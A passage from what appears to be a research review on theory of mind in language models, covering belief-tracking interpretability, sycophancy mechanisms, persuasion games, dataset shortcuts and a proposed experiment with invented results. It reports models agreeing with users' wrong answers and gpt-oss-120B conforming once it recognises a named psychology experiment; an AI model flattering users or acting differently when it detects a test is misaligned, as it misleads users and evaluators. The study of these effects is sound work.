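A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), extended the comparison to paintings, dreams, the past and hypothetical situations. A model might read that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, or that it would be green if things were different. A subspace trained to control one kind of context also controlled the others, with 71 to 89% transfer across three model families, and belief followed the same pattern. But these models had only about 3 billion parameters. The main one, Qwen2.5-3B, was unreliable at inferring beliefs from what a character had seen, so the result applies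 best to beliefs that the text states outright.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, looked for parts of language models that specialise in processing mental states. In 20 models, they found the units (single numbers in the activations) whose values differed most between stories about mental states and matched controls, some of which involved outdated photographs or timetables. Setting these units to zero lowered scores on theory-of-mind tests and on tests of pragmatics, which is working out what speakers mean beyond what they literally say. This suggests that the two abilities share components.

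The evidence for specialised components is weak, though. Disabling the "social" units lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.25 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, only 0.06 more than disabling the same number of the least responsive units. For pragmatics, the figures were 0.30 and 0.07. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from disabling that many units, whichever they are. The researchers also predicted that scores would fall more on pragmatics than on basic language tests, but the difference wasn't reliable. In a follow-up, disabling the "social" units hurt the models' object tracking about as much as their theory of mind, as we would expect if tracking beliefs relies on general machinery.

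The simplest wording account, that the model associates "thinks" with falsehood, can't explain the shared heads, because none of Sahin and colleagues' three questions about characters contains "thinks" or "believes", and Python code contains no belief verbs. A more abstract template could explain them, as the researchers acknowledge, because all of their prompts have the same simple structure.

Whether the results support the speaker account depends on what counts as representing a mental state. A model that keeps Anna's colour separate from the real one, and retrieves hers when asked about her, represents what she believes. But it could do this without representing how beliefs and desires lead to actions, which Muchovej and colleagues require for a theory of mind. Sahin and colleagues did not test whether the same heads also help with desires and motives, which photographs and lists do not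 have.

Their method could also have missed machinery specific to reasoning about minds. They patched activations only at the end of the prompt, when the model may already have reduced the whole story to "outdated" or "up to date". Alice's belief is outdated because she couldn't see the truck move, while the photograph is outdated because the photographer took it too early. Working out what Alice believes from what she saw requires some grasp of how seeing leads to believing, and a specialised mechanism would be most useful at that step. Sahin and colleagues say that their results don't rule out circuits specific to belief.

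### When the belief is the user's

Alice, Anna and Carla are all characters, but two other studies look inside a model while a user states an opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* compared "I believe" with "They believe". The other study is *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, by Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026). The models in all of this research are old, and many are small.

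| Study | Whose belief | Models examined internally | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | A character's | Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B | 2023 |
| Prakash and colleagues | A character's | Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B, Qwen2.5-14B | 2024 |
| Steele and colleagues (belief and fact) | A character's | Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2, 7 to 14 billion parameters | 2023–2024 |
| Steele and colleagues (other contexts) | A character's | Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B, Falcon3-3B | 2023–2024 |
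| Sahin and colleagues | A character's | Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-2-27B | 2024 |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Mostly characters' | 20 Qwen2.5, Llama, Falcon-3 and Gemma-2 models | 2024 or earlier |
| *When Truth Is Overridden* | The user's | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 |
| Chen and colleagues | The user's | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B | 2024 |

None of these models has a built-in reasoning mode. A model that writes out its reasoning can track a belief partly in that text. These experiments don't cover this, so they can't explain why DeepSeek R1 did so badly on users' false beliefs.

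*When Truth Is Overridden* tested seven models, which agreed with a user's wrong exam answer 63.7% of the time on average. To see when the user's opinion took effect in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers decoded each layer's activations as if that layer were the last, which gives a provisional answer at each layer. For about the first ten of 32 layers, these answers were similar with and without the opinion. They diverged around layers 16 to 19, after which the right answer gained a clear lead only when the opinion was absent. The researchers describe this as the opinion overriding what the model has learned, though it looks more like the opinion stops that knowledge from emerging.

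They also patched activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, which reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%. The reverse patch induced sycophancy. But they patched at layer 32, the last layer, where the activations already almost determine the answer, so the results reveal little about how the opinion influenced the answer.

Chen and colleagues located that step more precisely. They chose questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after a user said something like "I believe the answer is (B)". As a control, they swapped the letters of two options without stating any opinion, which changed the correct letter. They then patched in activations from the original question, layer by layer, and measured how far this restored the original answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching had almost no effect on the letter-swapped question until layer 17, where the model retrieves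 its answer. On the question with the opinion, patching began to have an effect around layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the end of the prompt before the model retrieved an answer, and before the running guesses showed it.

In Llama, a small set of early attention heads carried the user's opinion, and disabling them removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. In Mistral and Gemma, this information was spread over more heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also found information about sycophancy in a sparse set of mid-layer heads in the newer Gemma-3, but probes alone can't distinguish heads that carry the opinion from heads that carry the final answer.

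The researchers started each of the model's replies with "I believe the answer is (", the user's own words, so a model could agree just by continuing the phrase as the user had. But largely the same heads mattered for trivia questions without lettered options, and when the user described the answer without using any of its words, so simple copying is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Different heads were involved when the user only asked "Are you sure?", which suggests that models process being doubted differently from being given an opinion.

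These heads seem to carry the content of the user's opinion, however the user phrases it. This isn't enough to establish the speaker account, because the heads might carry any suggested answer, whoever suggested it. If they responded just as strongly to James's opinion, the extra effect of "I" would have to come from somewhere else. The sequence resembles the one Sahin and colleagues found, in which an earlier group of heads influences what a later group retrieves. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from them whether the mechanism is the same.

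Claims of expertise provide more direct evidence on whether a model represents the speaker. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, some users introduced themselves as novices in a subject and others as recognised authorities. This changed each model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average activations for beginners, intermediates and experts were also nearly the same, with cosine similarities from 0.90 to 0.997, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity between an expert who said "I" and an expert whom the prompt called "they" was −0.04, which means the directions were almost unrelated.

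The model distinguished sharply between "I" and "they" but hardly at all between a novice and an expert. This is some evidence against the view that agreement comes from weighing testimony, because an expert's opinion should then count for more. The distinction between "I" and "they" doesn't by itself favour either that view or the view that the model responds to wording.

The researchers conclude that the models don't encode expertise internally. Their evidence doesn't quite establish that, because two groups can have similar average activations and still differ in ways a probe could detect. It's safer to say that these models made little use of expertise. Larger and newer models may differ. In Ni's experiment, Qwen3.5-27B gave a professor's note more weight than another participant's, though not reliably once Ni reworded the prompt.

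## Whether models act on the beliefs they attribute, and what training changes

If a user mentions being new to chemistry, a model has reason to explain what a mole is, even if nobody asks it whether the user is a novice. People who understand someone's perspective use it this way without being reminded. Most theory-of-mind tests can't show whether models do the same, because they ask directly what someone believes, which already signals that the belief is important.

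### Predicting a player and playing against one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use "literal theory of mind" for the ability to predict what others will do and "functional theory of mind" for the ability to adapt to them. They measure adaptation by regret, which is the reward a player misses by not making the best response to the other player:

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r*ₜ is what the best response would have earned in round t, and rₜ is what the player actually earned.

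In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Regret measures how far a player's score falls below the best possible score, so always playing the winning move gives a regret of 0, while playing at random gives an average of 1 per round. Llama-2 70B Chat predicted the opponent's move correctly 92% of the time, yet its regret was 0.86 per round. If it had played the best response to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.12.

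Even with the opponent's actual next move in its prompt, Llama-3 70B did worse than a simple program that learned the game from scratch. Its regret was 0.24, and the program's was 0.08.

These models are old, and neither prediction accuracy nor regret is much evidence about whether a model represents another player's mind. After fifty rounds of Rock, a program that continues text will predict another Rock without any notion of an opponent. A player can also learn that Paper keeps winning without predicting the opponent's moves. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 may have done this, since it had a regret of only 0.07 but predicted just 64% of the moves. Against opponents that reacted to its play, its regret rose to 0.91. Riemer and colleagues deliberately define functional theory of mind so that it doesn't require a model of the other player's mind, so low regret can't establish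 that a model reasons about the speaker's perspective. High regret despite accurate predictions does show that the predictions weren't guiding the play.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this mismatch the knowing–doing gap. A milder form appears when models answer questions about stories. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of questions about characters' mental states but only 28.9% of questions about what the characters would do next. Each question had two options, so the model did much worse than guessing. It was probably predicting behaviour from the facts of the story instead of from what the character knew.

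Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score on behaviour to 63.2%, so it could use the information once the prompt drew attention to it. Showing it an answered question from a related story raised the behaviour score to 66.0%. But this also lowered its score on judging the characters' actions from 26.2% to 14.0%, whereas a model that had learned to reason from the character's perspective should have improved on both.

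### A game about who knows what

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) designed a game in which the model has to act on what it knows and what its teammate knows. The model is player A, its teammate is B, and their opponents are C and D. The model reads a description of people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between closed containers. Anyone outside the room can tell who comes and goes but not what happens inside.

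At the end, the prompt names a player who must say what is in one of the containers. A right answer earns that player's team a point. Before then, the model can ask a player what a container holds, tell a player what it holds, or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point.

If B left the room before someone replaced the ball in the bag with a banana, the model should tell B about the banana. If B was there throughout, the model should pass. If the model has to answer and left the room while the others stayed, it should ask B, since someone may have changed the contents. Ackerman balanced the scenarios so that a model that always made the same choice would score 50%.

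None of the models did notably better than chance at recognising their own ignorance when they had to act without writing out their reasoning. Some recent models matched people on the tasks about other players. With written reasoning, the best of the 28 models were nearly perfect on every task. Ten people, recruited through online AI alignment channels, did well on all the tasks.

Ackerman then ran two control experiments on capable models answering without written reasoning. The first replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The second kept the story but had the model answer a question in one word instead of choosing an action. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

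| What the model has to recognise | Original game | List of who knows what | One-word question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the contents itself | 53.2 | 91.9 | 61.5 |
| Whether its teammate knows them | 89.3 | 98.1 | 95.0 |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3 | 97.4 | 99.7 |

The last figure is for a slightly different question, which was what the teammate believed when that belief was false.

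The models could therefore name a teammate's false belief almost every time, but they often wasted half a point telling B something B already believed. Most seem to have relied on a surface cue in the game. A model that told B the answer whenever B had left the room would get every scenario in the second row right but only half of those in the third, because B is outside the room whether the belief is true or false. Six of the seven models scored between 53% and 63% on the third-row task. GPT-5.2-chat scored 98.3% on both tasks, so it must have used more than B's absence.

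The models failed differently when the task concerned their own knowledge. They also did badly when asked whether they knew for certain what the container held, so they weren't failing to act on something they had recognised. In the game, five of the seven scored exactly 50%, as they would if they had made the same choice every time.

However, the scoring makes the game itself weak evidence of this failure. A model that asks B and then answers correctly gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. A model that passes and names the object it last saw gains p points on average, where p is the probability that the object is still there. Asking is better only if p is below 0.5, so a player who thinks the apple is probably still in the box is right to pass, even though Ackerman counts this as a mistake. The one-word question doesn't have this problem, so the 61.5% is better evidence than the 53.2%.

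For a model that had left the room, the list also included the sentence "Things can happen while you are out of the room," which is a strong hint. The improvement to 91.9% may be due as much to that sentence as to having everyone's knowledge listed in one place.

When models wrote out their reasoning about their own knowledge, they tended to do worse if they referred to themselves as "you" and better if they used "I". Very frequent use of "I" went with reasoning in which the model repeatedly stated that it knew the answer. Taking the first-person view may help a model apply the rules to itself. But the prompt also calls the player "you", so "you" in the reasoning may only show that the model is copying the story's wording instead of working through the story. Ackerman didn't assign the pronouns, so the correlation doesn't show which explanation is right. DeepSeek R1 also failed in one example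 while using "I".

Better evidence that models track other players comes from making the stories harder. Adding irrelevant events had little consistent effect on models without written reasoning, but adding events that changed what players knew or believed lowered the scores of models that had previously done well. We would expect this if those models kept a record of each player's knowledge, and the stories' added length alone would not easily explain it. Models with written reasoning showed a similar effect when judging other players' knowledge but not their own, so they may have judged their own in some other way.

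### Changing what someone believes

Persuasion seems to require a model to use another person's perspective, since a good argument depends on what the listener knows and wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with OpenAI's o3 in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. The persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals, each of which affected three things the target might care about, such as the safety of language models.

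The persuader knew all nine effects, but the target knew only five. Revealing two particular effects would persuade the target, while revealing everything would make the target prefer a different proposal. The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in the "revealed" condition, but had to ask in the "hidden" condition. The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered information and always chose the proposal that best fitted its values. People then took the program's place, first using values the researchers assigned them and later using their own.

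| Target | What the target knew and valued | o3 succeeded | Human persuaders succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 could use information about the target that it already had, but it did no better than chance when it had to find that information out. In the hidden condition, it asked an average of 4.7 questions per game and disclosed 5.3 effects, while people asked 6.1 and disclosed 2.5. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 relies on associations between preferences and arguments, whereas people have a causal model of how a belief changes a choice.

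The results don't fully support that conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that o3 might have trouble planning over many steps, or might rely on cues a more cooperative partner would provide. People also did slightly worse against the program when they could see its knowledge and values, which should have made the task easier, so their scores must depend on something besides their ability to infer a target's mental state.

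The results with human targets are a reason not to treat persuasion as proof of understanding. When the targets had assigned values that o3 couldn't see, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game but succeeded half the time. Given the same disclosures, the program would have chosen o3's proposal in 2% of those games. The human targets almost never chose a worse option than the program would have, so bad choices alone don't explain the difference. They volunteered information, and some may have gone along with the persuader when two proposals seemed equally good. The 94% in the last row comes from only 18 games.

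A model can also change people's beliefs by controlling what they see. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals such as making Olivia believe a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The model can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception. Harder goals involved beliefs about other people's beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

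GPT-5 achieved about 80% of the goals that involved false beliefs, compared with 55% for people who had passed two practice tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 48% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%. Slater and colleagues also turned each goal into a story with questions about who believed what. Sonnet answered every question correctly for 81% of the stories and Gemini for 84%, so both were much better at identifying beliefs than at acting on them.

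GPT-5 had no such gap, scoring 77% on the questions. But it often succeeded in one format and failed in the other. It achieved 82% of the goals whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of those whose questions it had got wrong. If its answers and actions came from the same understanding of each situation, wrong answers should have predicted failure much more strongly.

GPT-5 scored 80% and o3 scored 6%, but this doesn't show that the newer model has solved the problem. Olivia has no hidden knowledge or preferences. She goes wherever the model sends her and believes whatever she last saw, and the model arranges everything she sees. A model could achieve many of the goals by following a general recipe of showing someone an object, sending them away and moving it. Slater and colleagues don't rule out such shortcuts, and they found that GPT-5's success varied more between settings, such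 as a hospital and a hotel, than people's did.

Models may also be worse at influencing a partner without words. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes 16 models that process both images and text. Most failed to produce nonverbal signals that pointed in a coherent direction, and their partners failed to act on the signals that did. Instructing the models to reason to a particular depth about other minds didn't reliably change their behavior.

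### Speaking from one side of a table

Some words depend on who is speaking. The same spoon is "mine" when one person speaks and "yours" when the other does. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could choose such words correctly. A picture showed a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table with four objects. The model had to speak as one of the children and say which object that child or the other child preferred, choosing from four messages such as "I prefer mine" and "You prefer yours". In another task, the model chose between "this one" and "that one".

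People and most of the seven models did best with ordinary nouns, worse with "mine" and "yours", and worst with "this one" and "that one". With "mine" and "yours", people scored 93% and the best model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 85.7%. With "this one" and "that one", people scored 83% and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 70.2%. The comparison isn't exact because people saw speech bubbles and lines of gaze, while the models got a written description and a green square around the object.

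When Dong and colleagues stopped telling the models which child they were, the scores of the three best models fell. The other four models, all small, hardly changed or improved slightly. The best models were therefore using the speaker's position and not just describing the scene. But all seven also depended on sentences in the prompt that said who owned what. Without those sentences, scores on possessives fell sharply, even though each object's place on the table still showed whose it was.

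Instructions to consider who was speaking, who had the preference and who owned the object brought the three best models close to people on possessives. Similar instructions with advice about distance helped much less with "this one" and "that one". The models confused "I" and "you" less often but kept confusing near objects with far ones, so some of the gap between models and people comes from poor spatial reasoning rather than failure to take the speaker's perspective. Dong and colleagues say their task isn't a test of theory of mind. It shows that these models could speak from a given position fairly well, though less reliably than people, and that a reminder helped.

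### Finding shortcuts before training

If models can use a perspective when reminded, training might teach them to do it without the reminder. But training on a flawed test can teach models to exploit its flaws. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (June 2026), Zhong, Lai and colleagues therefore audited eight theory-of-mind datasets before training on any of them.

They had a language model look at a sample of questions and propose rules that might give the answer without any reasoning about minds. They turned each rule into a program and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. If A is the rule's accuracy and A₀ is the accuracy of guessing or always giving the commonest answer, whichever is higher, they counted the rule as a shortcut when

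A − A₀ ≥ 0.2

and the difference was statistically significant. With A₀ at 30%, for example, a rule had to reach at least 50%. A second check measured how well simple features, such as the length of an option or the words it shared with the story, predicted whether it was correct.

Four of the eight datasets failed, including FANToM, which tests models on conversations that people join and leave. The worst was Hi-ToM, which has questions about what one character thinks another thinks a third thinks. The correct answer was nearly always the place where the object was when the first character in that chain left the scene. Following that rule alone scored 95% overall and 99% on the most deeply nested questions.

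A model doesn't necessarily use the shortcuts in a dataset. On the four flawed datasets, following the shortcuts scored more than 10 points higher than GPT-4o did, so GPT-4o can't have been following them consistently. Training on a flawed dataset is riskier than testing on it, because training rewards a model for finding the shortcuts. After training on ExploreToM, one of the flawed datasets, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters improved from 62% to about 95% on that dataset but fell from 44% to about 35% on Hi-ToM. A dataset that passes the audit may still contain shortcuts that neither check could detect.

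### What reinforcement learning improved

Zhong and colleagues used the four datasets that passed to compare two ways of training Qwen2.5-7B. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to produce the correct answer directly. In reinforcement learning, it wrote out its reasoning before answering, and training made a response more likely if it earned a higher reward than the model's other attempts. The model was rewarded for a correct final answer and for following the required format, not for sound reasoning.

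The table gives accuracy on OpenToM (stories) and ToMATO (conversations). It also includes ExploreToM as a test of transfer, although that dataset had failed the audit.

| Test | No extra training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, after training on OpenToM | 46.4 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| OpenToM questions about beliefs about beliefs, after training only on simpler ones | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
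| ToMATO, after training on OpenToM | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| ExploreToM, after training on OpenToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |

The advantage came from combining reinforcement learning with written reasoning. Without written reasoning, reinforcement learning reached only 78.7% on OpenToM, below supervised training. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on examples of good written reasoning, so it can't show how much reinforcement learning itself contributed.

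Much of the improvement was in the reasoning the trained model wrote. When the researchers gave the original model this reasoning without the final answer, its accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. But training didn't entirely close the knowing–doing gap. In about 15% of the trained model's errors, its reasoning was right but it still chose the wrong option.

Zhong and colleagues also made small edits that reversed the correct answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". On OpenToM, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 66.0% after supervised training and from 89.1% to 81.2% after reinforcement learning. They then calculated the smallest possible share of originally correct answers that stayed correct after the edit. If a is the accuracy before and b the accuracy after, that share is

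(a + b − 1) / a

This gives at least 59% for supervised training and 79% for reinforcement learning. On ToMATO, the figures were 70% and 84%.

These results make it less likely that reinforcement learning merely taught the model habits specific to OpenToM. Supervised training apparently did teach such habits, since it made the model worse at ToMATO. But the model trained with reinforcement learning gained only 3 points on ToMATO, and its larger gain, 9 points, was on the dataset with known shortcuts.

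Better transfer also fits the general-machinery account. A model that has learned to write down who was present, what changed and whom the question is about will do better on new stories, and probably on outdated photographs too. A model can also respond to "dislike" without taking anyone's perspective, because the word itself points to a negative answer whoever the character is.

The training questions were about characters, so even a real improvement in following characters' perspectives might not help with the user's. DeepSeek R1, which was also trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, handles characters' false beliefs well but did very badly on users' false beliefs in KaBLE.

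## Experiments that would separate the two explanations

DeepSeek R1 may do badly on KaBLE either because the false belief is the user's or because the prompt says "I believe". The two always occur together in KaBLE, so the benchmark can't separate these explanations. Separating them requires prompts that state the user's belief without "I" and someone else's belief with "I". Dubois and colleagues ran half of this experiment by comparing "I believe" with "the user believes", but they didn't include a second person whose belief was stated in both forms. The design below is a proposal, and its results are all invented.

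### Crossing the belief holder with the pronoun

The user is called Priya, and she has a colleague called James. Each of these prompts ends with the options Yes, No and Undeterminable:

- **User, "I":** "My name is Priya and I work with James. I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Does Priya believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?"
- **User, named:** "My name is Priya and I work with James. Priya believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Does Priya believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?"
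- **Colleague, quoted:** "My name is Priya and I work with James. James says, 'I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia.' Does James believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?"
- **Colleague, named:** "My name is Priya and I work with James. James believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Does James believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?"

The correct answer is always Yes. The opening sentence identifies Priya as the user, because the phrase "the user believes" left it unclear who the user was. Half the runs should swap the names, in case models treat "James" differently after seeing so many test questions about him.

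People sometimes say things they don't believe, so a careful reader might answer that James's belief can't be determined from his quoted words. Stating in all four prompts that Priya and James always say what they think would remove that reason for doubt.

All four questions use a name so that the last sentence doesn't change with the pronoun. But people rarely ask about themselves by name, and the failure in KaBLE may depend on the words "Do I believe", so the experiment should also include KaBLE's original question. If a model failed on that question but passed on all four new prompts, something about the way the user asked would be causing the failure, and the crossed design would tell us little about it.

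### Reading the results

KaBLE has 500 false claims, so each prompt can have 500 versions. From the four accuracies, a researcher can calculate two averages:

holder effect = (colleague quoted + colleague named) / 2 − (user "I" + user named) / 2

pronoun effect = (user named + colleague named) / 2 − (user "I" + colleague quoted) / 2

The table gives four invented sets of results, in percentages and percentage points.

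| What matters | User, "I" | User, named | Colleague, quoted | Colleague, named | Holder effect | Pronoun effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The holder | 60 | 62 | 84 | 85 | 23.5 | 1.5 |
| The pronoun | 60 | 85 | 62 | 84 | 0.5 | 23.5 |
| Both | 60 | 73.5 | 73 | 84.5 | 12 | 12.5 |
| Only the user's own "I" | 60 | 84 | 85 | 85 | 13 | 12 |

In the top row, the holder effect is 84.5 − 61 = 23.5 and the pronoun effect is 73.5 − 72 = 1.5. The usual comparison, between the user's "I" and James's name, gives a gap of 25 points in that row and 24 in the next, although the two gaps have opposite causes.

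These figures would vary a little by chance. The standard error of an accuracy a, measured on n claims, is √(a(1 − a)/n), which for 500 claims is 2.2 points at 60% and 1.6 at 85%. Each effect averages over four accuracies and has a standard error of about 1.9 points. In the top row, the 95% interval is therefore 19.7 to 27.3 for the holder effect and −2.3 to 5.3 for the pronoun effect. The holder clearly matters in that row, but the pronoun might not matter at all, or might matter by up to about 5 points.

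An experiment of this size could easily miss a small pronoun effect. Dubois and colleagues found a gap of 0.22 in log-odds between "I" and "the user" on their sycophancy scale. The same gap in the log-odds of a right answer would change accuracy here by about 4 percentage points on average, and an experiment with 500 claims per prompt would detect it only slightly more than half the time. Halving the error would take four times as many different claims, not repeats of the same ones. Because all four prompts use the same claims, comparing a model's answers claim by claim would usually help too.

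The two mixed rows have nearly the same average effects but support different interpretations. In the "both" row, changing "I" to a name adds 13.5 points for Priya and 11.5 for James. In the bottom row, it adds 24 for Priya and nothing for James, so the failure occurs only when a live user says "I believe". Either account can explain that, although the wording account requires the further assumption that the learned response to "I believe" doesn't extend to quotations. The averages don't show the difference between the rows, so researchers should report all four accuracies, both as percentages and as log-odds, since percentages have less room to move near 100.

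Each model's results should also be reported separately, because averaging a model that responds only to the holder with one that responds only to the pronoun would produce the same pattern as the "both" row.

### Ruling out other causes

Yes is always the right answer, so a habit of saying Yes or No would affect the scores. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which examines how tag questions affect sycophancy in 106 models, similarly criticizes Braun's experiments because a design that runs in only one direction can't separate agreement from a preference for a word. KaBLE has a true version of every false claim, so it can also supply questions whose right answer is No. For example, after Priya says she believes that Sydney is the capital, the model can be asked whether she believes that Canberra is. A model that checks the facts instead of what Priya said will answer Yes, while a model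 that merely tends to say No will be right.

The order of the options and the presence of "Undeterminable" can change a model's answers, so the experiments should check for both effects. Yes should appear in each position equally often, and some runs should offer only Yes and No. Other runs should leave out the statement of belief and show only the question and options. If a model answers No more often about Priya than about James in those runs, part of the holder effect does not depend on what either of them said.

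Letting the model reply freely would show whether the effect persists without answer options. The question could be "What does Priya think the capital of Australia is?", and "Sydney, though it's actually Canberra" would count as correct. Graders shouldn't know whose belief is at issue, so the researchers should first replace every name and pronoun that refers to a person with "the person".

The prompt that quotes James's belief is a few words longer than the others. Neutral padding can give all four prompts the same number of tokens and put the claim equally far from the question. The experiment should also include the 500 true claims. If naming Priya lowered accuracy on those too, the odd phrasing would be reducing accuracy whether or not she was mistaken.

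People should answer the same questions while playing an assistant who gets messages from Priya. Hu and colleagues recommend measuring human performance instead of assuming it is perfect, and Trott and colleagues found that people share the models' sensitivity to "thinks". If people also hesitated more over Priya's belief than over James's, a similar gap in a model would look more like a normal reaction to a strange request than a defect.

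### Recognising the experiment

KaBLE has been public since 2024, and false-belief stories are much older, so a model could answer as it does because it recognizes the purpose of such tests. Bose (2026) studied this problem in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* using classic psychology experiments, including Solomon Asch's conformity test. In Asch's test, several actors give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and roughly a third of real participants go along with them.

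Bose put language models in the participant's place in the Asch experiment, where they responded after five scripted answers. Some prompts named the experiment, and others presented the same questions as an ordinary group task. Some used the textbook lines, and others used strings of invented symbols that the models were unlikely to have seen.

When the prompt didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B never conformed in 120 trials with either lines or symbols. When the prompt named it, the model conformed 83.3% of the time with lines and 39.2% with symbols. In some of these replies it stated the correct length and then said it would follow the group. A researcher who ran only the version that named the experiment would have concluded that the model gives in to social pressure.

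Naming the experiment had almost no effect on two Llama models. But when the prompt also described the participant as warm and cooperative, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46.2% of the time with lines and 3.8% with symbols. Most of its conformity depended on the familiar lines, as it would if the model were recalling the textbook experiment. The comparison is a little uncertain because the Llama models also made more mistakes on the symbols when they answered alone.

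Bose told the models which experiment they were in, so the results don't show whether they would have recognised it themselves. The experiment's name may simply have worked as an instruction. Bose proposes testing this by giving the models a wrong name, but hasn't yet done so. Several models that Zheng and colleagues tested did recognise Moore's paradox unprompted, naming it in their written reasoning.

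Models don't always reproduce the result of a familiar study, though. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) had ten models take part in reconstructions of 12 well-established studies of human behaviour, and the models reproduced the human findings inconsistently.

The crossed design can include Bose's missing condition. Some prompts would not label the task, some would call it a theory-of-mind test, and others a fact-checking test. If the holder effect appeared with only one label, it would be hard to describe as the model's normal way of treating speakers.

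New content is hard to design well because it can remove the model's knowledge along with any memory of the test, as another of Bose's experiments shows. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Such a number typically had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimates of real quantities, but when the quantities were invented, the model gave an answer close to the number. That may have been reasonable when it had nothing else to go on.

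An invented claim would do the same to KaBLE, because a model would have no basis for correcting the belief. The prompt should therefore supply the fact: "The Tarrow Bridge opened in 1931. Priya believes that it opened in 1947." Even then, an effect that persists with new content may still be learned. When Bose named an experiment on how people choose between a gamble and a sure thing, gpt-oss-120B showed a larger effect with an invented scenario than with the textbook one. The model may have learned the general pattern of the expected result, but Bose used only one scenario of each kind.

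### A rule for quoted speech

Even if a model shows a holder effect of 23.5 points after all these checks, it may have produced that result without considering what Priya or James has in mind.

In English, "I" normally refers to whoever is speaking, but inside quotation marks it refers to the person quoted. A model could learn to read James's quoted "I" as "James", and to read "Priya" as "the user" after "My name is Priya". The four prompts would then reduce to two. If the model had also learned to check what users claim and to report what other people claim, it would produce a clean holder effect. It would need to track whose belief was whose, but nothing else about either person.

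Models follow the rule that "I" inside quotation marks refers to the person quoted, though not always. In *Un-considering Contextual Information*, Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025) gave four models sentences such as "Peter says that I am smart", with and without quotation marks around Peter's words, and asked who "I" was. Without quotation marks, the models were right 99% of the time on average. With them, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored above 94% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 89%, but DeepSeek V3 fell to 17% when the surrounding story suggested the wrong person.

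A model that made DeepSeek V3's mistake would attribute James's quoted belief to Priya. It would do badly on that belief and appear to show a pronoun effect. The researchers should therefore ask each model, in a separate conversation, who "I" refers to in the quoted prompt, and exclude models that answer incorrectly.

The experiment could avoid quotation marks by using Turkish. *Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me* (2024) explains that in some Turkish sentences about a reported belief, the word for "I" can mean either the speaker or the person whose belief it is. The same sentence could then express Priya's belief in one context and James's in another. Oğuz and colleagues note that earlier models, including GPT-4o, interpreted this word very poorly, so newer models would first have to pass a comprehension check. Even a perfect result could be explained by the learned habit of checking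 users' claims, so the experiment has to vary something else about the person to test for more than that habit.

### What the person saw, and what to tell them

A good experiment could vary what Priya has seen, since that should change what she believes even if the prompt never states her belief. This is harder when she is the user, because if she tells the model that someone moved a parcel while she was out, she already knows about the move.

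The model therefore needs another source of information. Priya could write, "James and I left a parcel in the store room at noon. Where do I think it is now?", and the prompt could include a delivery log, with a note that neither of them has read it. The log records that Omar moved the parcel to the front desk at 2 p.m., and ends with either "Priya was present" or "James was present". Changing the name from Priya to James should change the answer about Priya from the front desk to the store room, and the answer about James from the store room to the front desk. The researchers can again cross this change with the pronoun by having Priya use her own name instead of "I".

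Every version must mention both places, because a model could copy the answer if only one appeared. In a test by Steele and colleagues about what one character thinks another believes, a small model scored 94% when the text mentioned one colour and 28% when it mentioned two. Every version should also name someone as present, because naming someone in only some versions might give the model a hint.

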